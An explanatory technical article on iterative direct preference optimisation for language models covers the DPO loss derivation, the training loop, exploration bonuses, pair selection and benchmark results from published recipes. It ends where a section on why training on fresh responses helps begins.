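# Iterative direct preference optimisation for language models: how it works and how it is evaluated

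## Preference pairs, the Bradley-Terry model and the DPO loss

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a method for fine-tuning a language model on comparisons. Each training example is a prompt with two responses, one of which a person or another model preferred. Training increases the language model's probability of giving the preferred response relative to the other. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) proposed the method as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure behind ChatGPT, which first trains a separate model to predict people's preferences and then optimises the language model against those predictions. Iterative DPO consists of several rounds of ordinary DPO, each with new responses and new comparisons.

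### Policies and preference pairs

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the text so far. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model can therefore be treated as a *policy*, written $\pi(y \mid x)$, which gives a probability distribution over responses $y$ for every prompt $x$. Any particular long response is extremely improbable, so calculations use the logarithm of its probability, which is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities.

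After pretraining, a policy does little but continue text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it names George W. Bush and then moves on to the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. People or other models supply good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability of the tokens in them, giving every token the same weight (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*). The model learns to imitate these responses, but it sees none that it should avoid. Imitation is also an imprecise way to select the best of what a model has absorbed. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a coding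 assistant, which should understand common programming mistakes well enough to correct them, yet write in the manner of the rarer good code.

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, a winner, $y_w$, and a loser, $y_l$. People find such pairs fairly easy to judge. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RLHF Workflow* that raters struggle to give accurate absolute scores and do better when they choose between two options. When comparing, they also don't have to agree on what a four out of five means. Choosing is also easier than writing a good response. The winner only has to be better than the loser, so both may be wrong, and the pair doesn't record how much better the winner was. In an early data-collection effort at the AI company Anthropic, raters gave their preference on an eight-point scale, but according to Lambert, the researchers reduced the answers to a plain choice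 for training.

Comparisons are noisy too. When Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to choose between summaries of Reddit posts from two competent models, two people agreed on the same pair 65% of the time. Agreement rose to 87% when one summary came from a setting that people rejected in 83% of cases. A usable model of preferences therefore has to give each response some chance of being preferred, with the chances closer to even when the responses are closer in quality.

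### The Bradley-Terry model and the reward model

The standard choice dates from 1952. The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each response to a prompt has a numerical score $r(x, y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Equal scores give a coin flip. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference counts, so adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt changes no preference at all. That looks like a technicality, but the derivation of DPO turns on it.

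*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) treats the sigmoid as one of a family of functions that could convert score differences to probabilities. Any non-decreasing function $g$ would work if $g(z) + g(-z) = 1$, so that the two responses' probabilities of being preferred add up to one. The more important assumption is that scores exist at all, which rules out, for example, circular preferences (A over B, B over C, and C over A).

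Nobody observes the scores, so RLHF estimates them with a reward model. The usual recipe takes the SFT model, replaces the layer that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single number, and fits the result by maximum likelihood. In other words, training looks for the parameters $\phi$ under which the labels that people actually gave would have been most probable. This amounts to minimising

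$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over the preference pairs. If the reward model puts the winner ahead by 2, the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. If it puts the loser ahead by 2, the pair adds 2.13, so confident mistakes dominate the training signal.

Overfitting is the main practical hazard in training a reward model. In OpenAI's early RLHF work, as Wang and colleagues describe it, labellers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. These pairs overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when they were scattered through the data, so the team had to keep all pairs from one prompt in a single batch. Dong and colleagues trained their reward model, built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, for one pass over the data,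 which Lambert describes as common practice.

### Reward minus a penalty for straying

With a reward model in hand, the obvious next step would be to find the policy with the highest average score. It works badly. The reward model is accurate only for responses resembling those it learned from, and a policy that can move anywhere tends to end up where the scores are high and wrong, or to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. RLHF therefore sets the expected reward against a penalty for leaving a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the SFT model:

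$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over responses drawn from the policy being trained, of the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability under that policy and its probability under the reference policy. It is zero if the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Because the responses are drawn from the policy being trained, the divergence is more sensitive to text the policy adds than to text it drops. It is only 0.69 if the policy drops half of what the reference policy would write, by probability, and keeps the rest in proportion, but it becomes large if the policy starts to produce text to which the reference policy gives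 almost no probability, and it grows without limit as that probability goes to zero.

The coefficient β determines how much extra reward is needed to justify a given departure from the reference policy. At β = 0.1, making a response ten times as probable as it was under the reference policy requires about 0.23 of extra reward. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference.

The average reward is taken over text that the policy generates token by token, and ordinary gradient descent cannot differentiate through that sampling step. Reinforcement learning is the classical solution. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) samples responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and adjusts their probabilities, using clipping to keep each step small. It also uses a second learned network, the value model, to estimate the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) drops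 the value model and instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each one's score with the group's average.

PPO uses a lot of memory and compute in this setting because it keeps the policy, the reference policy, the reward model and the value model in memory together and generates text throughout training. DPO needs only the policy and the reference policy, and it doesn't generate text during training.

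### Deriving the DPO loss

The derivation starts from a fact that predates DPO: the objective above has an exact solution, whatever the reward function. Write $h_\pi(x,y)$ for the log ratio, the logarithm of $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. The divergence is the average of $h_\pi$ over the policy's own responses. The expected reward is an average over the same responses, so the two terms combine into one average of

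$$r(x,y) - \beta\, h_\pi(x,y).$$

Dividing by β and flipping the sign turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of

$$h_\pi(x,y) - \frac{r(x,y)}{\beta} \;=\; \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The right-hand side nearly has the form of a divergence between the policy and whatever stands in the denominator. The one obstacle is that the denominator, summed over all responses, does not come to 1. Call that sum $Z(x)$ and divide by it:

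$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Now $\pi^*$ is a probability distribution, and the quantity to minimise for each prompt is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. It is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and the results rescaled to sum to one. At β = 0.1, if one response's reward is 0.3 higher than another's, its odds against the other are multiplied by $e^3$, about 20.

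As a recipe for building a model the formula is useless, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response that could possibly exist. Rafailov and colleagues read it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(x,y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The troublesome sum is still there, but it now sits in a term of its own that depends only on the prompt. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and in that difference the term cancels:

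$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_{\pi^*}(x,y_w) - h_{\pi^*}(x,y_l)\big]\Big).$$

No reward appears any more. The probability of a label depends on the optimal policy and the reference policy alone, and so maximum likelihood can fit the policy directly, just as it fitted the reward model. Putting a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$, with log ratio $h_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$ gives the DPO loss:

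$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big].$$

This is the reward-model loss with $\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$, usually called the *implicit reward*, as the score. The substitution loses no generality if the reference policy gives every response nonzero probability. Any reward function can then be written in this form by adding a term that depends only on the prompt, which changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy.

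The DPO derivation uses the Bradley-Terry assumption at only one step, where it converts a difference in rewards into a probability. The earlier steps hold for any reward function and assume nothing about how people choose. If the labels do not follow from rewards in this way, the loss can still be computed and training will still lower it, but the resulting policy is no longer optimal for people's actual preferences. Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version for the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to full rankings, but practitioners seldom use it.

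### What the gradient does

The loss for a single pair depends on four log probabilities, those of the winner and the loser under both the policy and the reference policy. The reference policy does not change during the run, so its log probabilities can be computed beforehand in one pass over the data. Lambert estimates that this halves peak memory.

Suppose β = 0.1 and, partway through training, the log ratio $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is +2 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The policy then makes the winner about 7.4 times as probable as the reference policy does, and the loser a little over a third as probable. The implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, so the margin is 0.3. The implied preference for the winner is $\sigma(0.3)$, about 0.574, and the loss is $-\log 0.574$, about 0.554. At the start of training, when the two policies were identical, the implied preference was 0.5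 and the loss was 0.693. The odds of the winner over the loser have grown about twentyfold since then, but the implied preference has risen by only about seven percentage points.

The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}\Big[(1-p_\theta)\;\nabla_\theta\big(h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big],$$

where $p_\theta$ is the implied preference for the winner. The reference policy is fixed, so a change in a log ratio $h_\theta$ is a change in the policy's own log probability.

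Gradient descent moves in the opposite direction to the gradient, so each step raises the winner's log probability and lowers the loser's. The factor $1-p_\theta$ is a weight between 0 and 1. The weight is large when the implicit reward orders a pair wrongly and close to zero when it orders the pair correctly by a wide margin. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the language model could degenerate. The table shows one pair in several situations.

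| Log ratio, winner | Log ratio, loser | β | Margin | Implied preference | Loss | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| −1 | +2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.426 | 0.854 | 0.574 |
| −1 | −4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.574 | 0.554 | 0.426 |
| +2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.201 | 0.182 |

The loss contains no explicit penalty for departing from the reference policy, but β still affects how far the policy moves. An implied preference of 0.9 requires the two log ratios to differ by about 22 at β = 0.1, but only by 4.4 at β = 0.5, so the larger value requires a much smaller departure from the reference policy. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

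The row with log ratios of −1 and −4 has the same loss as the worked example, even though the winner has become *less* probable than it was before training. This is because the loss depends only on the gap between the two log ratios. According to Lambert, both probabilities often fall in real runs, with the loser's falling further. The lost probability must shift to other responses, possibly ones that appear nowhere in the data. How much harm this does in practice is not well established.

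The loss measures change from the reference policy, so it can fall while the policy still favours the loser. Suppose the reference policy makes the loser $e^5$ (roughly 150) times as probable as the winner. The shift in the worked example still brings the loss down to 0.554, but the loser remains about seven times as probable. This point is central to the argument in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, where Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the reference policy is not too far wrong.

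That seems too strong. The algebra above holds whichever response the reference policy favours. If the true difference in reward is 0.3 and β is 0.1, the exact optimum of the RLHF objective also shifts the log odds by 3 and also leaves the loser ahead, as they acknowledge. Their worry about the gradient is better founded. The weight on a pair shrinks as the winner's log probability rises relative to the loser's, regardless of where the two started. At β = 0.1, a winner that starts 5 behind in log probability catches up while the weight is still 0.38, so a gap of that size is no great obstacle. A winner that starts 50 behind catches up only when the weight has fallen to 0.007. Log probabilities add up over tokens, so a winner could easily start that far behind just by being a few hundred tokens longer than the loser.

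### Why a fixed dataset goes stale

DPO was originally an *offline* method: it trains on responses collected before the run begins. Ideally the reference policy generates those responses, but in practice people reuse public datasets written by other models. When the model behind a dataset was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tuned their own model on the preferred responses, so that the reference policy would at least resemble the source of the data.

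The patch helps only at the start of the run, because training changes the policy while the dataset stays fixed. The gradient acts directly on the probabilities of the responses in the pairs, and affects other responses only through generalisation. The dataset has no pairs in which a response is rejected for a new bad habit the policy may pick up during training, or in which a response better than any of the recorded winners is preferred, should the policy begin to write them.

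Training can move the policy very far from the starting model. Dong and colleagues cite Anthropic's early RLHF work, in which the average ratio between a response's probability under the policy and under the starting model rose above $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion, during training. That run used PPO, and a DPO run may not move as far. Over a response of 200 tokens, the ratio comes to only about 13% of extra probability per token. Even so, the starting model would hardly ever have produced what the trained policy typically wrote, so a dataset sampled from the starting model would contain almost nothing like it. Dong and colleagues think training on such a dataset alone is unlikely to find the optimal policy.

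In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues left open whether a DPO policy could label responses itself and so learn from prompts without preference labels. In iterative DPO, the current policy writes new responses, the policy itself or another source labels them, and training applies the same loss again.

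## The training loop, step by step

The name Iterative DPO comes from *Some things are more CRINGE than others* (2023), in which Xu, Lee and colleagues at Meta proposed a different loss, Pairwise Cringe. This loss raises the probability of the winner's tokens and pushes the probability of each of the loser's tokens below that of an alternative from the model's own top predictions. A sigmoid gate switches the loss off once the winner is comfortably more probable than the loser. The team trained with this loss in two rounds, then used DPO in the same two rounds for comparison and called that version Iterative DPO.

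One experiment used AlpacaFarm, a package of training data, reward models and automatic evaluation for methods that learn from preferences. Training began with a Llama 7B model that had undergone supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 demonstrations, and the first round used 10,000 pairs with human labels. For the second round, the model from the first wrote four responses to each of 20,000 further prompts. AlpacaFarm's reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt formed a pair. Training then restarted from the supervised fine-tuned model on both the old and new pairs. On 805 test prompts, DPO's win rate against OpenAI's Davinci-003 was 50.2% after one round and 53.6% after two, averaged over three random seeds. The win rate for Pairwise Cringe, another preference optimisation method, rose from 52.0% to 54.7%.

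With either loss, the second round added more than the 1.1 points that separated the two losses at the end. It is less clear why the round helped, because it introduced new prompts and a reward model's labels along with the fresh responses.

### The loop as an algorithm

With $\pi_t$ as the current policy, one round goes as follows:

1. Choose a batch of prompts.
2. Sample $N$ responses to each prompt from $\pi_t$.
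3. Have the labeller score or compare the responses.
4. Form preference pairs and drop the uninformative ones.
5. Train on the pairs with the DPO loss, relative to a reference policy, to obtain $\pi_{t+1}$.
6. Decide which policy will be the reference in the next round, and return to step 1.

Every step can be done in more than one way. The table compares Xu and colleagues' choices with those of two later recipes, one from Dong and colleagues and one from Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Exploring Language Models*. All three recipes pair the best response with the worst.

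| | Xu and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 2, the first on human-labelled pairs | 3 | 3 |
| Prompts per round | 10,000, then 20,000 new ones | 20,000 new ones | About 20,000 new ones |
| Responses compared per prompt | 4 | 8 | 1 fresh, 2 from a public dataset |
| Pairs from earlier rounds | Kept | Kept | Dropped |
| Reference policy | Not stated | SFT model throughout | Previous round's model |

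### Prompts and responses

Each round usually uses new prompts. Reusing old ones takes less work, but the policy has already been trained on pairs of responses to them, and its new responses are likely to resemble the ones preferred in earlier rounds.

Some prompts can be more useful for training than others. A model's responses to "Are you an AI assistant?" are nearly interchangeable, while its responses to "How to hack a computer?" may range from refusal to full instructions. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2025) measure this variation by the variance of the preference probabilities across pairs of sampled responses. They prove that a prompt's DPO gradient cannot exceed a constant times the cube root of that variance. The bound is loose, since reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 lowers it only by a factor of 10. Their experiment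 on UltraFeedback, the public dataset that Zhang and colleagues also used, is more persuasive. Using the dataset's original labels, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave a better model than training on all of them. However, they selected prompts for a single offline run, and the results may differ in a loop.

The main settings for sampling are the number of responses and the temperature. At temperature 1, the policy samples from its own probabilities, while lower temperatures shift probability towards the more likely tokens. Dong and colleagues sampled half of each prompt's responses at 1.0 and half at 0.7. They specify eight responses per prompt in their algorithm but mention 16 in their description of the data.

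### Forming pairs

Pairing the best response with the worst produces a wide gap in quality. If the scores for a prompt followed a normal distribution, the expected gap would be 1.1 standard deviations with two responses, 2.1 with four, 2.8 with eight and 3.5 with sixteen, so each doubling of the number of responses widens the gap by less. A wide gap makes a noisy labeller less likely to get the order wrong. This matters because the DPO loss uses only the order and ignores how clear the labeller's preference was.

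The approach also has drawbacks. The highest of eight scores is more likely than a typical score to be an overestimate, so the winners will include responses that the labeller overrates. The method also discards the other six responses. Using every possible pair would give 28 pairs instead of one, but they would overlap heavily, as pairs from the same ranking did in the early reward-model data. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore other pairings.

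If the best and worst responses are identical, the two halves of the gradient cancel, so Dong and colleagues drop the pair. A tie in score between two different responses is worse, because the label is arbitrary but training will still raise the probability of one relative to the other.

Zhang and colleagues instead have a labeller rank one new response from the current policy alongside the winner and loser already in the dataset. The highest- and lowest-ranked of the three become the new pair, so when the policy's response ranks second, the pair doesn't include it.

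### Old data, starting weights and the reference policy

Keeping earlier pairs protects what the policy learned in earlier rounds, but part of each training set then consists of responses that the policy no longer writes. Training also takes longer if each round restarts from the SFT model and uses all the pairs so far, since three rounds then process one batch, then two, then three. Dong and colleagues instead started each round from the previous round's model, which halved their training time with no loss of performance that they could detect. Restarting does keep problems from an earlier round's training out of the weights, although they can still persist through the data.

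The starting weights and the reference policy are separate choices. Dong and colleagues continued training from the latest model but measured every log ratio against the original SFT model. With a fixed reference, the optimum is the same in every round. Further rounds improve the estimate of the reward for the kinds of responses the policy has begun to generate.

A refreshed reference moves the optimum. He, Yuan and Gu (2024), in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, work out where it goes. If $r_t$ is the implicit reward learned in round $t$, the policy after $T$ rounds is

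$$\pi_T(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t(x,y)\Big).$$

When the reference is refreshed each round, the rewards add up. If every round learns the same reward, $T$ rounds at $\beta$ give the same result as one round at $\beta/T$. For example, suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and one response's reward is 0.3 higher than another's. With a fixed reference, training multiplies the odds of the first response over the second by about 20, regardless of the number of rounds. With three refreshed rounds, it multiplies them by about 8,100.

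The pull towards the SFT model therefore weakens with each round, and in the limit the policy gives only the highest-reward response. He and colleagues treat this as the goal and prove that, with unlimited data, the shortfall from the best achievable reward shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$. This convergence is desirable if the reward accurately reflects what people want, but dangerous if it doesn't. Refreshing the reference model can also make long runs unstable.

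He et al. add momentum, a standard technique for speeding up optimisation. After each round, they move the log probabilities further in the same direction, by a fraction α of the change that round made. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained for three such rounds scored 1.78 points higher than one trained with ordinary iterative DPO on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses against a baseline model's. Part of this gain may come from momentum having the same effect as a smaller β, because their formula gives the reward from an early round a weight that approaches $1/(1-\alpha)$. At α = 0.5, that reward would count almost twice.

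### One prompt through a round

Suppose the prompt is "Why is the sky blue?" and the SFT model writes four responses. The scores below are invented. The last column shows each score minus 0.001 per character, a length penalty that Dong and colleagues tried.

| Response | Score | Characters | Score after length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct and detailed | 1.9 | 1,600 | 0.3 |
| B: correct and brief | 0.7 | 300 | 0.4 |
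| C: correct but vague | 0.6 | 500 | 0.1 |
| D: wrong, says the sky reflects the sea | −0.4 | 900 | −1.3 |

Without the penalty, A and D form the pair. Their scores differ by 2.3, so the Bradley-Terry model gives A a 91% chance of being preferred to D. B and C differ by only 0.1, so a label on that pair would be almost random. With the penalty, B replaces A as the winner, and the new pair trains the model to write shorter responses.

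In the pair A and D, both log ratios start at zero. If training on the whole batch moves A's to +1.5 and D's to −3.5, then at β = 0.1 the margin becomes 0.5, the implied preference for A is 62%, and the loss falls from 0.693 to 0.474.

In the second round, the updated policy answers a different prompt, and the labeller picks a winner and a loser. The first round's training has partly carried over, so the winner's log ratio against the SFT model is already +2 and the loser's is −1. If the SFT model is still the reference, the pair starts with a margin of 0.3, and the log ratios have to move apart by another 2 to bring the margin to 0.5. If the first round's model is now the reference, both log ratios start at zero and have to move apart by 5 to reach the same margin, which puts them 8 apart relative to the SFT model. Progress from earlier rounds therefore counts towards the margin only if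 the reference stays fixed.

### An open recipe

In 2024 Dong and colleagues published the data, code and models for an entire pipeline. They applied supervised fine-tuning to Meta's Llama-3-8B base model using public instruction data, then trained a reward model, and then ran three rounds of DPO, each with two passes over the pairs and β = 0.1. They also trained a model that compares two responses directly, and it was better than the reward model at judging reasoning. They preferred the reward model for the loop, partly because ranking eight responses takes eight evaluations, whereas comparing every pair takes 28. It is also easy to subtract a length penalty from a score.

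The main measure was the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for judges' preference for long responses. The SFT model scored 10.2%, offline DPO 22.5% and iterative DPO 31.3%. On Arena-Hard, a similar benchmark with harder prompts and no length adjustment in these results, they scored 5.6%, 22.4% and 29.1%. Meta's instruction-tuned model of the same size scored 22.9% on AlpacaEval 2 and 20.6% on Arena-Hard. Scores on knowledge and coding tests hardly changed, while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 74.2% to 79.8% with offline DPO and 80.7% with iterative DPO.

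Two variations show how much depends on steps 3 and 4. When the scores came from UltraRM-13B, an older reward model more biased towards long responses, three rounds of iterative DPO reached only 20.7% on AlpacaEval 2, less than the offline run. The length penalty made responses about 42% shorter, raised the AlpacaEval 2 score to 38.1% and lowered the Arena-Hard score to 22.1%. This one extra term in the scoring changed the results about as much as switching from offline to iterative training. Dong and colleagues could also raise the AlpacaEval 2 score to 44.8%, but performance on academic benchmarks then fell sharply. They chose their final model partly by reading its responses to random prompts.

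### Exploration

A policy that samples from itself mostly gets labels on the kind of response it is already likely to produce. Exploration means deliberately sampling responses whose quality is uncertain, because labels on those are more informative. Dong and colleagues describe an ideal in which one policy is the best guess so far and a second stays fairly close to it but samples responses about which the data provide little information. Nobody can compute the second policy exactly for a language model, so they vary the sampling temperature and pair the best sampled response with the worst as substitutes.

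Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove that passive sampling can fail. In their example there are only two possible responses, and the reference policy almost never gives the better one. Online DPO then has a substantial chance of not finding it within $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ labelled pairs, which is about 134,000 pairs at β = 0.01 but only six at β = 0.05. The result holds for β below roughly 0.087, which excludes the 0.1 that Dong and colleagues used, although what counts as a small β depends on the scale of the rewards. The proof shows that the problem exists when a policy is allowed to move far from its starting point, but not that it affects ordinary runs.

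Their remedy adds one term to the DPO loss:

$$\min_\theta \;\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{(x,\tilde y)}\big[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde y\mid x)\big].$$

Here $\tilde y$ is a response from the reference policy, and α sets the strength of the bonus. This α is unrelated to the one in He and colleagues' momentum. Minimising the second term makes the reference policy's usual responses less probable, which leaves more probability for unusual ones.

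The DPO derivation gives the extra term a better justification than novelty alone. For the optimal policy, the log ratio $h$ satisfies $\beta h(x,\tilde y) = r(x,\tilde y) - \beta \log Z(x)$, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the highest value of reward minus penalty that any policy can achieve on the prompt. For a given reward on $\tilde y$, a lower probability of $\tilde y$ therefore implies a higher achievable value. Among policies that fit the labels about equally well, the extra term selects one that implies that some responses are much better than the reference policy's usual ones. The next round samples from that policy, and either the labeller confirms that those responses are good or training on the new pairs corrects the mistake. Reinforcement learning theorists call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty.

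Xie and colleagues also change the sampling, at least in theory, by drawing one response in each pair from the current policy and the other from the reference policy. Drawing both from the current policy can stop the exploration from working when β is small. They prove that, with these changes, the number of labels needed no longer grows exponentially in $1/\beta$.

Zhang and colleagues independently arrived at the same extra term, also in May 2024. They began with a reward model that must fit the labels and also assign a high value to the best response it can find, then rewrote the reward in terms of the policy. Their reference model is the previous round's model, so the term lowers the probability of the responses that model usually wrote. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 from both papers.

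| Starting model | Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Dong and colleagues' SFT version | Iterative DPO | 23.27 | 23.68 | 27.33 |
| | With bonus (Xie and colleagues) | 22.14 | 24.65 | 29.35 |
| Zephyr-7B, SFT version | Iterative DPO | 20.53 | 22.12 | 22.19 |
| | With bonus (Zhang and colleagues) | 20.52 | 21.84 | 24.25 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Iterative DPO | 30.89 | 33.91 | 33.17 |
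| | With bonus (Zhang and colleagues) | 31.09 | 33.53 | 34.67 |

After the third round, the bonus is ahead by 1.5 to 2.1 points in all three comparisons, with little or no advantage before that. The agreement is encouraging, but the gaps are small, and Xie and colleagues warn that a different random seed alone can shift a win rate by three or four points. They also tested Dong and colleagues' final model, which learned from the best and worst of eight responses rather than from two. It beat their own method on AlpacaEval 2, with a score of 31.7%, but scored lower on Arena-Hard, at 23.1% against 27.2%. Sampling more responses and keeping the best and worst is therefore a serious alternative to the bonus, though it takes four times as many responses.

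### Choosing which pairs to label

Active selection has the same aim, but it leaves the loss unchanged and uses the labelling budget on the pairs that look most informative. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared one such rule with random selection in online DPO. At each step the policy wrote several responses per prompt. The active rule kept the prompts on which the policy's responses had the lowest average log probability, a sign of uncertainty, and from those took the pairs with the largest gap in implicit reward. The random rule drew pairs uniformly. Both rules had the same number of labels and ran for 625 training steps.

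The experiments covered four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, three kinds of data (harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions) and labellers ranging from a small, weak reward model to GPT-5. The team measured each policy's win rate against its SFT model and the change in its average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. Most results are averages over three seeds.

Random choice had a higher win rate than active selection in all six comparisons that used a GPT-5 model as the labeller. On general instructions with Qwen2.5-7B and the full GPT-5, the win rate was 54.7% for random choice and 49.0% for active selection, so active selection did not improve on the SFT model. On harmlessness with Qwen3-1.7B and GPT-5-mini, the rates were 85.1% for random choice and 66.4% for active selection. Active selection preserved slightly more benchmark accuracy in the harmlessness runs with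 GPT-5-mini. It took 181 seconds per cycle, compared with 9 for random choice.

Oh and colleagues see one possible use for active selection, which is preventing collapse. When Gemma-2B trained on harmlessness data with a safety reward model as the labeller, random selection lowered benchmark accuracy by an average of 9.6 points, with a standard deviation of 15.9, roughly what one collapsed run out of three would produce. Active selection did not lower accuracy. But in one test on general instructions, using Llama-3.2-3B and the weak reward model, active selection lowered accuracy by an average of 9.4 points, while random selection raised it by 1.1. With only three seeds per setting, a single bad run can decide these comparisons, so the evidence for a protective effect is thin.

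The study may be only limited evidence against exploration, because it tried a single selection rule and did not test the bonus of Xie and Zhang and their colleagues. The rule is also odd, since a large gap in implicit reward marks a pair that the policy already orders with confidence, and if the order is right, DPO gives the pair little weight. Guo and colleagues, who found a benefit from selecting prompts, used an external reward model's scores rather than the policy's own probabilities. Pairing the best response with the worst also relies on the labeller's scores. Selection may work better when the information comes from outside the policy. If people supply the labels, a reward model can save them effort by screening prompts before anyone reads a response. If the reward model is itself the labeller, screening already involves the work of labelling, so selection saves only training time.

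### Rounds in released models

Snorkel AI's version of Mistral 7B was an early public model trained with this loop. Its labeller was PairRM, a comparison model with only 0.4 billion parameters. The trained model had a length-controlled win rate of 26.4% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.1% for Mistral's own instruction-tuned model. Dong and colleagues cite the 26.4% result as evidence that a small labeller can be enough.

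The largest well-documented case is Meta's. Dong and colleagues report that the first Llama 3 chat models, released in April 2024, were trained with rejection sampling (fine-tuning on the best of many sampled responses), DPO and PPO. For the Llama 3.1 models, released in July, Meta's technical report describes six rounds of supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. People compared responses from the latest models, and the team discarded pairs in which the preferred response was only slightly better. Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO so that the pairs resembled what the current policy would write. Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less compute and performed better at this scale.

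Several later open recipes run DPO only once and do the repeated sampling during reinforcement learning. Alibaba trained its Qwen2.5 models with a single offline DPO stage, then GRPO. The Allen Institute for AI trained its Olmo 3 reasoning models, from November 2025, with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

Some recent research on iterative DPO aims to reduce labelling. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) starts from an existing preference dataset and samples fresh responses for only some of its prompts. A small neural network takes as input a measure of how well the current policy agrees with the old pair and outputs a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. With probability $1-w$, the policy writes new responses to the prompt and a reward model picks a fresh pair from them. Training then combines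 the two losses, with weight $w$ on the old pair and $1-w$ on the new one. If the algorithm doesn't draw a fresh pair, it skips the prompt for that round. Yang and colleagues report better scores than standard online methods with 42% less online labelling.

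## Why training on fresh responses helps

Many comparisons of offline and iterative training start from one set of preference pairs. The offline run applies DPO to them directly. The iterative run fits a reward model to the same pairs and uses it to label new responses from the policy. The iterative run usually ends up better, which is odd because the reward model's only information about people's preferences comes from those pairs.

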